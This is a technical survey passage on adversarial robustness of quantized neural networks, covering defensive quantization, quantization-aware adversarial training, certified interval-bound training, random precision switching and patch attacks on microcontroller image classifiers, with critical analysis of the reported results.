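$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le k\, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. With 28 layers at 1.2 each, a perturbation could grow up to 165-fold. If no layer's constant exceeds 1, it cannot grow at all.

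For a weight matrix, the constant is the largest singular value, which is too slow to compute for every layer at every training step. But a matrix whose rows are orthogonal and of length 1 has only singular values of 1, so Lin and colleagues penalise departures from that:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_l \lVert W_l^T W_l - I \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Strictly, orthonormal rows require $W W^T = I$, but with the usual sum-of-squares norm the two penalties differ only by a constant, so training is the same.) A residual network needs one more change, because each block adds its input to its output and can double a perturbation. DQ replaces this sum with a weighted average.

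The Wide ResNet gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10, with only the activations quantized, $\beta = 0.001$ and FGSM at 8/255:

| Activations | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, FGSM | DQ, clean | DQ, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5-bit | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4-bit | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3-bit | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2-bit | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
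| 1-bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

DQ removes the penalty for low precision and makes the 1-bit network usable on clean images. Most of the gain over the ordinary 32-bit network comes from the regularizer, which adds 9.8 points without any rounding. Rounding then adds at most 2.7 points.

However, FGSM is a weak attack. Under PGD at the same limit, a 1-bit DQ network kept 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary 32-bit network. DQ is more useful when added to adversarial training, where it raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%.

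Lin and colleagues also tested for gradient masking with attacks generated on a separately trained VGG-16 and concluded that DQ consistently improves black-box robustness. This holds for their adversarially trained networks, but without adversarial training, DQ reduced accuracy under transferred PGD from 64% to 50%.

Defensive quantization (DQ) was designed to make rounding useful as a defence, but it may be hard to scale. Song, Fallon and Li (2020) tried to replicate it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*. They got weaker results than Lin and colleagues had reported and found the regularizer too computationally demanding for deep and wide networks.

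### Adversarial training with the quantizer inside

Adversarial training is a contest between an attacker who maximises the loss and a defender who minimises it. Combined with quantization-aware training (QAT), it becomes

$$\min_{w,\,s}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_Q(x_i + \delta;\, w, s),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_Q$ is the network with its rounding steps, $w$ the stored floating-point weights and $s$ the quantization parameters. For each batch of images, the training program first attacks the quantized network with PGD, using the straight-through estimator (STE) for the gradients. It then updates the weights on the attacked images, again through the STE. PGD-7, a common choice for the attack, takes seven steps.

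Each update therefore takes eight backward passes instead of one. A single FGSM step would take less computation, but training with it causes gradient masking, in which the network's gradients no longer lead to effective attacks. When Lin and colleagues trained a 32-bit network this way, its accuracy was 94.18% under white-box FGSM but only 51.65% on FGSM examples generated from another network. Adding a random step before FGSM removed the masking.

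Instead of including quantization in adversarial training, a developer can adversarially train the 32-bit network and then apply post-training quantization (PTQ). This is simpler, and the developer can quantize one robust network for several devices. But the attacks generated during training don't account for the rounding that quantization introduces.

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, compared the two routes under PGD with 20 steps:

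| Training | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.015$ | $\epsilon = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 79.28% | 8.02% | 3.21% |
| Ordinary, QAT | 74.92% | 58.63% | 52.64% |
| Ordinary, PTQ | 71.77% | 15.53% | 8.32% |
| Adversarial, 32-bit | 78.25% | 75.30% | 74.53% |
| Adversarial, QAT | 71.83% | 69.27% | 68.60% |
| Adversarial, then PTQ | 65.29% | 63.46% | 62.85% |

They give no dataset, architecture or bit-width for these figures. They conclude that QAT makes adversarial training effective within the quantized domain, whereas PTQ distorts gradients and reduces robustness. The QAT network is 5.75 points ahead under attack at 0.03, but it is 6.54 points ahead with no attack. Under attack, the QAT network loses 4.5% of its correct answers and the PTQ network loses 3.7%, so PTQ reduced accuracy in general and did no extra damage to robustness.

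The 52.64% for ordinary QAT is the strangest figure, since this network had no defence. It almost certainly doesn't reflect robustness. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary QAT and attacked them with PGD at 8/255, nearly the same limit. Accuracy was 0.01% at 2 bits and 0.00% at 4, 6 and 8 bits.

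Gradient masking, the obvious explanation, doesn't fit the rest of the table. The PTQ network has rounding steps too, but they did not protect it. Masking by rounding also can't explain why the adversarially trained 32-bit network loses only 3.7 points, when comparable networks in experiments by Lin et al. and Li et al. lose 30 or more.

A transfer attack would explain every row. If Guesmi and colleagues computed the adversarial images once, on the ordinary 32-bit network, and tested all six networks on them, the 32-bit network would fail completely. The PTQ network, a rounded copy of it, would fail almost as badly. The QAT network, whose weights had changed in training, would resist about half the time, and the adversarially trained networks would be barely affected.

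Lin and colleagues measured a similar pattern when they used transferred PGD images. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 64% for an ordinary network and from 86.6% to 83% for an adversarially trained one. Guesmi and colleagues don't say which network they attacked, so this remains a guess, although they made the patches for their transfer experiments on 32-bit networks. If the guess is right, the 68.6% and 62.85% figures are also much too high for an attacker with access to the device.

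### Does the order matter?

Li and colleagues' experiments give a better comparison because their PGD attack clearly works. Their adversarially trained 32-bit network had 77.06% clean accuracy and 46.43% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Starting weights | Quantization | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PTQ | 87.91 / 0.02 | 91.98 / 0.00 |
| Robust | PTQ | 76.16 / 47.84 | 76.95 / 46.58 |
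| Robust | Ordinary QAT | 88.95 / 0.10 | 90.48 / 0.03 |
| Robust | Adversarial QAT | 76.18 / 48.48 | 77.41 / 47.36 |
| Random | Adversarial QAT | 72.17 / 45.83 | 74.41 / 46.79 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial QAT | 64.95 / 50.29 | 67.23 / 36.89 |

Simply rounding a robust network works about as well as adversarial QAT. The difference is less than one point at both precisions, while adversarial QAT needs the expensive inner loop a second time. (Li and colleagues write that robustness falls with bit-width on the PTQ route. Their own figures rise slightly.)

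In the third row, QAT on clean images, the standard recipe for recovering accuracy after quantization, eliminated the robustness within 60 epochs. Clean accuracy rose by more than 11 points, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy would think the step had gone well.

The 50.29% robust accuracy in the last row looks suspicious. It is the highest in the table and 13 points above that of the 8-bit network trained the same way, yet this network has the lowest clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was measured only with PGD, so gradient masking could explain the result. At 2 bits, none of the routes that involved adversarial training converged.

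Li and colleagues also tried a less demanding method that needs no adversarial images, in which the quantized network is trained to imitate a robust 32-bit one. An 8-bit network that started from robust weights had 48.16% accuracy under PGD, and 45.65% when trained on only 1% of the training images. Accuracy was 34.75% for a network that started from random weights and 18.52% for one that started from ordinarily trained weights. Imitation can therefore create some robustness by itself, but it works best on a network that is already robust.

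Song and colleagues inferred that adversarially trained networks are especially vulnerable to being quantized after training. When they rounded the weights of an adversarially trained Wide ResNet to 3 bits without quantizing the activations, its accuracy under PGD attack fell from 66.8% to 17.9%.

When Song and colleagues quantized to 3 bits with evenly spaced levels, clean accuracy fell from 87.27% to 19.84% for the robust network and from 95% to 47.92% for an ordinary one. The robust network then misclassified four out of five ordinary images, so it had no robustness to preserve. Li and colleagues used a piecewise quantizer, which puts more levels where most of the values lie. It preserved the robust network at 4 bits but failed at 2. The two groups' results are compatible if robustness depends on how well the quantizer preserves the network.

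Song and colleagues found a plausible reason for the greater damage. They measured the Lipschitz constant of the rounding error, which is the difference between the weights before and after quantization. It exceeded 2 in the last layer of the adversarially trained network, so that layer can amplify the error. They also say that adversarial QAT did worse than adversarial training alone, but they give no figures, and Li and colleagues' results contradict the claim at 4 bits and above.

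The defence that Song and colleagues proposed instead has two parts. They retrain the network on generated examples that widen the margin between the data and the decision boundaries, then pass the trained weights of the last few layers through a fixed curve:

$$F(x) = \text{sgn}(x)\, \frac{\ln(1 + \mu |x|)}{\ln(1 + \mu)}$$

With $\mu = 255$, the curve raised the 3-bit network's accuracy under PGD from 5.9% to 86.9% without further training, which is a reason for caution. The CW attack still reduced accuracy to 23.1%, and under the strongest FGSM setting accuracy was 90.7% in the white-box test but 51.7% in the black-box test. Song and colleagues themselves call the curve a gradient masking method. The retraining is more interesting because it kept clean accuracy at 90.14% after 3-bit rounding.

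### Tiny networks and faulty memory

Some groups hoped to get robustness and a small network from the same procedure. Panda (2020), in *QUANOS*, measured how strongly each layer responds to adversarial noise and set that layer's bit-width accordingly. At equal clean accuracy, the resulting network was 3 to 4% more robust and more than five times smaller than one with 8 bits throughout.

Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023) designed the network in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* for a microcontroller with 1 megabyte of working memory. They used QKeras, a Google library for QAT that lets the developer choose a quantizer for each layer. Their network has ternary weights, which take only three values, and needs 410 kilobytes of flash, compared with 4,496 at 32 bits. Training quantizes only some of the weights at first, preferring those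 that rounding changes least, and increases the share until every weight is quantized.

They attribute the network's robustness to Jacobian regularization, a known defence that adds the size of the network's Jacobian to the loss to make the output less sensitive to the input. Their proof that QKeras does this automatically relies on QKeras computing each layer's Jacobian during backpropagation, but every program that trains by backpropagation does the same. Their training loss is plain cross-entropy, with no term that would make the Jacobian smaller.

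The experiments don't fill the gap. On CIFAR-10, the ternary network had 80.6% accuracy without an attack and 80.8% under both FGSM and PGD. Ayaz and colleagues ran these attacks on only 100 images and limited the sum of all pixel changes to 0.6. For a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels, that limit averages about 0.15 brightness levels per pixel.

In the test with the gradient-free Square Attack, each pixel could change by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, which would reduce any classifier to chance accuracy, about 10%. The network still had 73.6% accuracy, so the attack missed changes within its limit that would have lowered accuracy much further.

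A later test on 10,000 images, in which the ternary network beat QUANOS, used PGD limits of up to 32/255. But the attack took seven steps of 2/255, which move a pixel by at most 14/255, so the higher limits hardly make it stronger. The 32-bit version of the network is also a poor baseline because it reached only 52.73% accuracy on clean images. The ternary network is useful because it is small and accurate, but its robustness remains unknown.

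Errors can also occur without an attacker, as when radiation flips a bit in memory. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, compared with one step for the bottom bit. *RESQ* (Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to withstand both small perturbations and bit flips, in three stages that follow ordinary training.

The first stage needs no adversarial images. It adds a little noise to each pixel, sets the lowest $k$ bits to zero, and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original image $x$ and the coarse version $x^q$:

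$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\, \lVert g(x) - g(x^q) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $g$ gives the logits. With $k = 4$, for example, pixel values of 165 and 174 both become 160, so the network learns to ignore differences of that size.

The second stage freezes the layers with the largest gradients, which the first stage presumably affected most, and trains the rest while flipping random bits in their weights. The last stage searches for a bit-width that meets targets for accuracy and reliability, quantizes the weights, and stores the most significant bits three times so that a majority vote can correct a flipped bit.

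With 1% of the bits flipped, the method raised a quantized ResNet-18's accuracy from 9.99% to 74.71%. Training on bit flips also improved accuracy under FGSM. The first stage alone made the network more sensitive to flips, so a defender who trains only against attacks may make the device less reliable.

The gains against attacks are harder to judge because the PGD attack used was probably weak. ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.1 rose from 12.68% to 31.01%, but an undefended ResNet-18 should fall to 0% well below that limit. In Gupta and Ajanthan's binary-network experiments, the 32-bit ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy at 8/255.

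EfficientNet improved from 46.57% to 83.55%, but with a perturbation limit of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small a change for an image with 8-bit pixels to contain. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues say EfficientNet needs a smaller limit because it is more robust, but a more robust model should need a larger one. Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, got slightly worse under PGD at half EfficientNet's limit.

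Their clean accuracies are also inconsistent. One table lists ResNet-18 at 92.82% before the defence and 91.69% after it, and another reverses the two numbers. They don't state which bit-width the search chose.

### Certified training for integer networks

All these results depend on the attack used to test them. Certification instead proves that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the network's answer. The proof has to cover the integer network, because a network verified in floating-point arithmetic can become vulnerable when quantized.

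In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) built proofs of robustness into training. Their method, QA-IBP, replaces each value in the network with a lower and an upper bound on the values an attacker could cause.

An example neuron has inputs 10 and 6, weights 3 and −2, and a bias of 4. The layer multiplies the sum by 1/4, rounds down, and clamps the result between 0 and 15. The attacker may change each input by 1.

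1. The inputs lie between 9 and 11 and between 5 and 7. Their midpoints are 10 and 6, and both have a radius of 1.
2. The midpoint of the sum is $3 \cdot 10 - 2 \cdot 6 + 4 = 22$. The radius uses the absolute weights, because the attacker can push each input in whichever direction hurts: $3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 = 5$. The sum lies between 17 and 27.
3. Multiplying by 1/4 gives 4.25 and 6.75, which round down to 4 and 6.
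4. The clamp changes nothing, so the neuron outputs 4, 5 or 6.

A second neuron has weights −1 and 2 and no bias. Its sum lies between −1 and 5, and its output is 0 or 1. If the two neurons' outputs are the scores for two classes, the first class wins whatever the attacker does, because its lowest possible score, 4, is higher than the second class's highest, 1.

If the attacker can change each input by up to 4, the bounds become 0 to 10 and 0 to 3, which overlap, so the proof fails. In this case an attack does exist, because inputs of 6 and 10 give scores of 0 and 3. In deeper networks the bounds often overlap even when no attack exists, because the method calculates them as if every neuron reached its worst case at once.

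The training loss is the amount by which a wrong class's upper bound exceeds the correct class's lower bound, which is 3 in the failed example. Gradients pass through the rounding using the STE, which doesn't weaken the guarantee because the final proof uses the actual integer arithmetic. Training starts with a limit of zero and gradually raises it to 4 steps.

If the bounds do not show whether the trained network is robust on an image, a verification program runs PGD inside the interval. If PGD finds no attack, the program halves the interval and repeats the process on each half. An integer network has finitely many inputs, so given enough time, this always ends with a proof of robustness or an attack. Lechner and colleagues allowed 20 seconds per image.

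Their 8-bit MNIST network had 99.2% clean accuracy and 95.6% certified accuracy at a limit of 4 steps, compared with 53% certified by the best earlier method, which used a logic solver. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, certified accuracy rose from 36% to 59.8%. Training accounted for most of the improvement, since the splitting reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images only from 19.23% to 18.51%.

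The method performed poorly on CIFAR-10. Depending on one training setting, the network had either 83.1% clean accuracy and no certified robustness, or 30% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified robustness at 4 steps. Lechner and colleagues traced this to the clamp. If a neuron's bounds have widened to −5 and 20, for example, the clamp turns them into 0 and 15. A small change to the weights then moves neither clamped bound, so the gradient is zero and the neuron stops learning. Larger networks had the same problem. Lechner and colleagues suggest choosing the quantization range to fit the bounds instead of the ordinary activations.

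### Small perturbations only

All these methods target small perturbations, whereas a patch is a large one. On a colour CIFAR-10 image, a change of 8/255 to every value has a Euclidean length of at most 1.7, while a 6 by 6 pixel patch can reach 10.4. Even if DQ kept every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, a patch could therefore move the output about six times as far. The first stage of RESQ trains the network to ignore the lowest bits of each pixel, but a patch also changes the highest bits.

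Among these works, only Guesmi and colleagues tested a patch attack. An 8 by 8 pixel LAVAN patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.17% on an ordinary 32-bit network, 81.56% after QAT and 85.24% after PTQ. Ordinary QAT made little difference against the patch, although it had seemed to preserve more than half of the network's accuracy under PGD.

Guesmi and colleagues also state that standard adversarial training fails against patches on QNNs. That may well be true, but their patch test includes no network trained on PGD images, only networks given ordinary training or patch-based adversarial training (PBAT), which adds patches to the training images.

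Interval bounds could in principle certify robustness to an adversarial patch. The verifier would let every pixel inside the patch take any value, hold all the others fixed, and repeat this for each possible position. Lechner and colleagues certified robustness only to small changes to every pixel, and full-range intervals would probably reach the clamp even sooner.

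## Changing the precision at random, from 2020

The defences above train a network to resist attacks at the precision it will run at. Another approach uses the differences between precisions. Bernhard and colleagues had found that many adversarial images made at one bit-width fail at another. If a device keeps changing its bit-width, an attacker's image could therefore be processed at a different bit-width from the one it was made for, and may fail.

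### Three networks and a vote

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combines networks of different precisions but does not choose between them at random. The ensemble has one 32-bit network and two low-precision networks with the same architecture, each trained separately from different random starting weights. All three classify every image, and the ensemble outputs the majority label. The 32-bit network is meant to preserve accuracy on clean images, and the other two are meant to add robustness. Sen and colleagues took the idea that low precision is robust from early work by Galloway, Rakin and others, but much of the robustness reported in that work reflected gradient masking.

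Compared with a single 32-bit network, the ensemble needs this much storage:

$$1 + \sum_i \frac{k_i}{32}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of bits per weight in the $i$-th low-precision network. The CIFAR-10 version has weights of 4 and 2 bits, so it needs 1.19 times the storage. Sen and colleagues kept the extra storage and computing time below 25% in all their main tests.

A server can easily store and run all three networks, but this is a heavy load for an edge device, which would otherwise run a single 8-bit network. Together the three use 38 bits per weight, almost five times as much. With a million weights they would take up 4.75 megabytes, more than twice the flash storage of the STM32F4 microcontroller, and an integer-only chip could not run the 32-bit network. An ensemble of three low-precision networks would be more practical. On MNIST it needed a quarter of the storage of one 32-bit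 network and had 98.8% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under FGSM was 56.9%, compared with 67.1% for the version with a 32-bit network.

These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, with a limit of 0.1 for FGSM, BIM and PGD:

| Network | Clean | CW | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 74.54% | 13.38% | 10.28% | 11.97% | 10.69% |
| EMPIR | 72.56% | 48.51% | 20.45% | 24.59% | 13.55% |

The large gain is under CW, which ran for only 50 iterations. Under PGD, the gain is less than 3 points. The attacks also look weak, because a change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, three times the usual limit, and an undefended network should have almost no accuracy at that size. The comparison with adversarial training is no more informative, because Sen and colleagues trained on PGD images with changes of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit, and the resulting network did slightly worse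 under attack than the undefended one.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested EMPIR with an attack aimed at all three networks together. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, less than a third of the limit in the original test. Although the networks differ, the attacker knows that all three vote on every image and can look for a change that fools the ensemble.

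### One set of weights at many precisions

Switching precision at random removes that certainty and needs only one network. A group at Rice University proposed it in *Double-Win Quant* (2021), usually cited as Double-Win Quantization (DWQ), after quantizing an adversarially trained network to several precisions and finding that attacks transferred poorly between them. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure in detail under the name random precision switch and adds a chip design for it.

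The developer first chooses a set of precisions, by default between 4 and 16 bits. Training then repeats these steps for every batch of images:

1. Draw a precision $q$ at random from the set.
2. Quantize the weights and activations to $q$ bits.
3. Attack this $q$-bit network with seven steps of PGD.
4. Update the stored weights on the attacked images, still at $q$ bits.

This is ordinary adversarial training with the quantizer included, except that the quantizer changes from batch to batch. All precisions share the same weights, but each has its own batch normalization layers. These layers rescale activations using the mean and variance recorded during training, which coarse rounding changes. Fu and colleagues found that this training also widened the gap between attacks made at the precision the network is running at and attacks made at a different one.

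At run time, the device picks a random precision for each input, quantizes the network to it and classifies the input once. This takes as much computation as running a single network, because there is no vote over multiple predictions.

Suppose the device draws from $K$ equally likely precisions and the attacker has made the adversarial input at one of them. If the attack succeeds with probability $S_{\text{same}}$ when the precisions match and $S_{\text{diff}}$ on average when they don't, the attack success rate (ASR) is

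$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{K} S_{\text{same}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) S_{\text{diff}}$$

Switching therefore helps only to the extent that $S_{\text{diff}}$ is lower than $S_{\text{same}}$. Adding precisions makes a match less likely, but it can't bring the ASR below $S_{\text{diff}}$.

Drawing a new precision for each input also gives the attacker more tries. If an attack works at only one of ten precisions, a camera that classifies 30 nearly identical frames a second has a 96% chance of drawing that precision at least once each second. This matters if a single wrong answer opens a door, but not if the device averages its answers over many frames.

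### What the switch needs from the hardware

The device can store one network for all precisions by keeping the weights at the highest precision and shifting away the lowest bits when it needs fewer. For example, the 8-bit integer 182 is 10110110 in binary. Shifting it four places to the right leaves 1011, or 11, which stands for 176 on a grid whose steps are 16 times as large. The separate batch normalization adds little, because the developer can merge it into the quantizer's scales and the layer's biases. A set of precisions that goes up to 16 bits still needs twice the weight storage of an 8-bit network.

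The arithmetic is harder. A chip built for 8-bit integers can run a 5-bit network by leaving three bits unused, but this saves no time or energy. The chip also cannot directly multiply 12-bit numbers. Fu and colleagues compared two existing chip designs that support several precisions. Stripes processes numbers bit by bit, so it can handle any precision, but it is slow at low precisions. Bit Fusion combines 2-bit multipliers and supports only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits. In both, the circuits that shift and add the partial results take up more than 60% of the multiplication unit's area.

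Their own design splits large numbers into halves. With $a = 16a_H + a_L$ and $b = 16b_H + b_L$, where each half has 4 bits,

$$ab = 256\,a_H b_H + 16\,(a_H b_L + a_L b_H) + a_L b_L$$

Four small multipliers can compute one 8-bit product or four 4-bit products. A layer adds up many such products, so the chip can add all the $a_H b_H$ terms before shifting the total. It can do the same for each other type of term. A sum of $n$ products then needs 4 shifters instead of $4n$. With this arrangement, the shift-and-add circuits take up 39.7% of the multiplication unit.

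In simulations of a 28-nanometre version, the design was 1.4 to 2.9 times as fast as Bit Fusion and 1.15 to 4.6 times as fast as Stripes. The developer can also restrict the set to low precisions when the battery runs down, but a device fixed at 4 bits loses the defence.

### Gains against pixel-level attacks

Fu and colleagues compared random switching with 32-bit networks that had the same kind of adversarial training. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with 20 steps rose from 51.17% to 65.15%, and increasing the steps to 100 made hardly any difference. Clean accuracy stayed at 82%. A larger network, WideResNet-32, gained 12 points under PGD but lost almost 4 on clean images. On ImageNet, with a different method of adversarial training, a ResNet-50 improved from 32.77% to 42.88% under PGD with 10 steps.

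They also ran three other attacks on the PreActResNet-18, including AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, and Bandits, a gradient-free attack that estimates its direction from the network's outputs.

| Attack | Limit | 32-bit | Random precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 47.18% | 54.56% |
| AutoAttack | 12/255 | 27.59% | 35.83% |
| CW | 8/255 | 57.88% | 71.44% |
| CW | 12/255 | 46.70% | 65.57% |
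| Bandits | 8/255 | 59.75% | 71.75% |
| Bandits | 12/255 | 46.04% | 70.52% |

The gain is smallest under AutoAttack, the strongest of the three attacks, at about half the gain under PGD. This may be partly because AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of its component attacks succeeds, so the device has to draw a favourable precision several times.

Fu and colleagues' own figures suggest that the defence shows one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed, which is that a larger limit hardly helps the attack. Under Bandits, raising the limit from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered the 32-bit network's accuracy by nearly 14 points but the switching network's by only 1.2. Fu and colleagues say that the defence shows none of the signs, and they take the Bandits result as evidence that it doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients. But Bandits compares the outputs for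 slightly different images, so if the precision changes between two queries, the comparison mixes the effect of the image with the effect of the rounding.

In these tests the attacker also drew a precision at random from the device's set. Fu and colleagues argue that an attacker could choose a more effective precision, but that the device could likewise favour more robust ones. But the attacker can try every precision beforehand and keep the best attack, while the device must draw a precision before it has any information about the input.

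### An attacker who averages over the precisions

The main objection is that an attacker who knows the set of precisions can look for a single change to the input that works at all of them, by averaging over them at every step. Athalye and colleagues and Popovic and colleagues defeated earlier random defences this way.

Fu and colleagues tested the random-precision defence with an attack they call E-PGD, which runs PGD on the averaged output of all the precisions. Accuracy fell from 65.15% under ordinary PGD to 60.14% on CIFAR-10, and from 41.74% to 37.58% on CIFAR-100. The accuracies under E-PGD are still 9 to 10 points above those of the 32-bit networks under PGD, so averaging removed about a third of the defence's gain. Running E-PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 changed little.

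This answers the objection more fully than Sen and colleagues did, but doesn't settle it. AutoAttack had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 54.56%, so the attack designed for this defence was weaker than a general-purpose one. Fu and colleagues don't report the obvious next test, which is AutoAttack on the averaged network. The true gain is therefore probably below 7 points, though it would still add to the gain from adversarial training, which accounts for most of the robustness.

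Some later work drops the training. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, switch speech recognition networks at random between three floating-point formats: 32-bit, ordinary 16-bit and BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range but fewer significant digits. They object that mixed-precision ensembles need too much memory and that truncating integers reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The second objection holds for the WideResNet-32 above but not for the PreActResNet-18.

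Their own method is usually harmless on clean speech. OpenAI's Whisper gets about 2% of words wrong whichever format it uses. But when one of their networks, trained in ordinary 16-bit precision, ran in BF16, its share of wrong words rose from 2.92% to 5.75%, and its share of sentences with an error rose from 32% to 59%. They still conclude that changing the format doesn't reduce accuracy.

Pizarro and colleagues also use the disagreement between formats to detect attacks. Their system transcribes each recording in all three formats and flags it if the transcriptions differ much more than they do for ordinary speech. Against an attacker who optimises over all three formats, they combine this check with a second detector that measures how uncertain the network is about each word. They report that the attacker then has to add clearly audible noise. An integer-only chip could not use these formats,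 but the same check would work with integer precisions if the device had time to run the network more than once.

### Why switching fails against patches

In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi and colleagues tested DWQ against LAVAN patches and measured the ASR separately at each bit-width:

| Bit-width | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| 8 | 82.4% | 71.3% |
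| 5 | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 61.2% |

On CIFAR-10, DWQ seems to give no protection. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) report that LAVAN patches made on an undefended 32-bit ResNet-56 succeed 86.43% of the time at 32 bits and 73.08% at 2 bits, so the defended network did slightly worse at both precisions. With patches of new sizes and positions, the ASR for DWQ changed by at most 1.3 points on either dataset. This is to be expected, since DWQ trains on pixel-level attacks and every patch is new to it.

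A table of fixed bit-widths puts a limit on what switching could achieve, although it doesn't test switching itself. If the device drew each of the five precisions equally often, the ASR would be the average of the five fixed-precision figures, which is 80.7% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on ImageNet. However the device drew among them, the ASR couldn't fall below the lowest figure in the column. Fu and colleagues' default set excludes 2 and 32 bits, and without those the average on CIFAR-10 is still about 80%.

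In the formula above, $S_{\text{diff}}$ is almost as high as $S_{\text{same}}$. For patches made on a 32-bit network, as in Guesmi and colleagues' transfer tests, $S_{\text{same}}$ is 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is 78.9%. Switching among the five precisions lowers the ASR by only 7 points compared with always running at 32 bits, and staying at 2 bits would lower it more. Because patches still work after rounding, the attacker doesn't need to know which precision the device will pick, or to average over the possible precisions.

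*TriQDef* also reports results for DWQ against two other attacks on CIFAR-10. At 2 bits, the ASR was 73.5% under GAP and 78.2% under PatchAttack, which needs no access to the network's gradients. The GAP figure is odd because the same paper gives 47.91% for an undefended 2-bit ResNet-56, which would mean that DWQ makes the network much easier to fool. Different patches are at least as likely an explanation, since Guesmi and colleagues averaged the DWQ results over several patch sizes and positions but used only 6 by 6 pixel patches in the undefended test.

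*TriQDef* also lists 82.4% and 71.3% as the LAVAN results at 5 bits, but the earlier paper gives them as the 8-bit results. Either way, the ASR stays above 60% at every bit-width. Random precision could still be useful during training if the training images contained patches, and QADT-R, a later defence from the same group, uses it this way.

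## Attacks and defences tested on microcontroller models, 2024 to 2026

Microcontrollers cannot use many of the methods described so far. TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for these chips, runs only networks that use 8-bit or 16-bit integers, so a developer who relies on it cannot run a 2-bit network or switch among many precisions. Costa and Pinto therefore took defences designed for 32-bit networks and asked which still work in these two formats and which fit on the chip.

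Costa and Pinto tested three small image classifiers. Two come from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark for microcontrollers. One of these is a ResNet-8 for CIFAR-10, and the other detects whether a 96-by-96-pixel photograph contains a person. The third classifier distinguishes four classes of coffee plant disease. They trained all three at 32 bits and then applied post-training quantization (PTQ). At 8 bits, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 91.0% on person detection, and stayed at 97.0% on coffee plants.

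The tests used ten untargeted attacks. Six need gradients, so their adversarial examples were generated on the 32-bit network and transferred to the quantized networks. The other four need only the network's outputs, so they could also be run directly on the quantized networks.

### Direct attacks without defences

These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under direct attack. The Square Attack appears twice, once with a limit on the overall (Euclidean) length of the change and once with a limit on the change to each colour value.

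| Attack | Output it needs | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Probabilities | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square, overall limit | Probabilities | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% |
| Square, limit per value | Probabilities | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Boundary | Label | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA | Label | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% |

The 8-bit network looks much safer in the first three rows mostly because of gradient masking, or something very like it. ZOO did not change any pixels when attacking the 8-bit network, so the 87.5% is the network's clean accuracy. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients by finite differences, as ZOO does, and found that 70% of the entries were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

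The Square Attack result is more surprising because the attack uses no gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps each change that increases the network's error. With a limit on the change to each input value, the attack left the 8-bit network at 82.3% accuracy. But when Costa and Pinto ran it on the 32-bit network and tested the resulting images on the 8-bit network, accuracy fell to 29.9%. This is probably because an 8-bit network also rounds its output probabilities, so a direct search cannot detect small improvements. Resistance to a direct Square Attack is therefore no better evidence than resistance to ZOO that an 8-bit network is robust.

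The Boundary and GeoDA attacks fooled the CIFAR-10 networks at every precision tested. Both search for the point where the predicted label flips, then try to make the change to the image smaller. Neither attack found any adversarial images on person detection, even at 32 bits.

### Are images further from the decision boundary?

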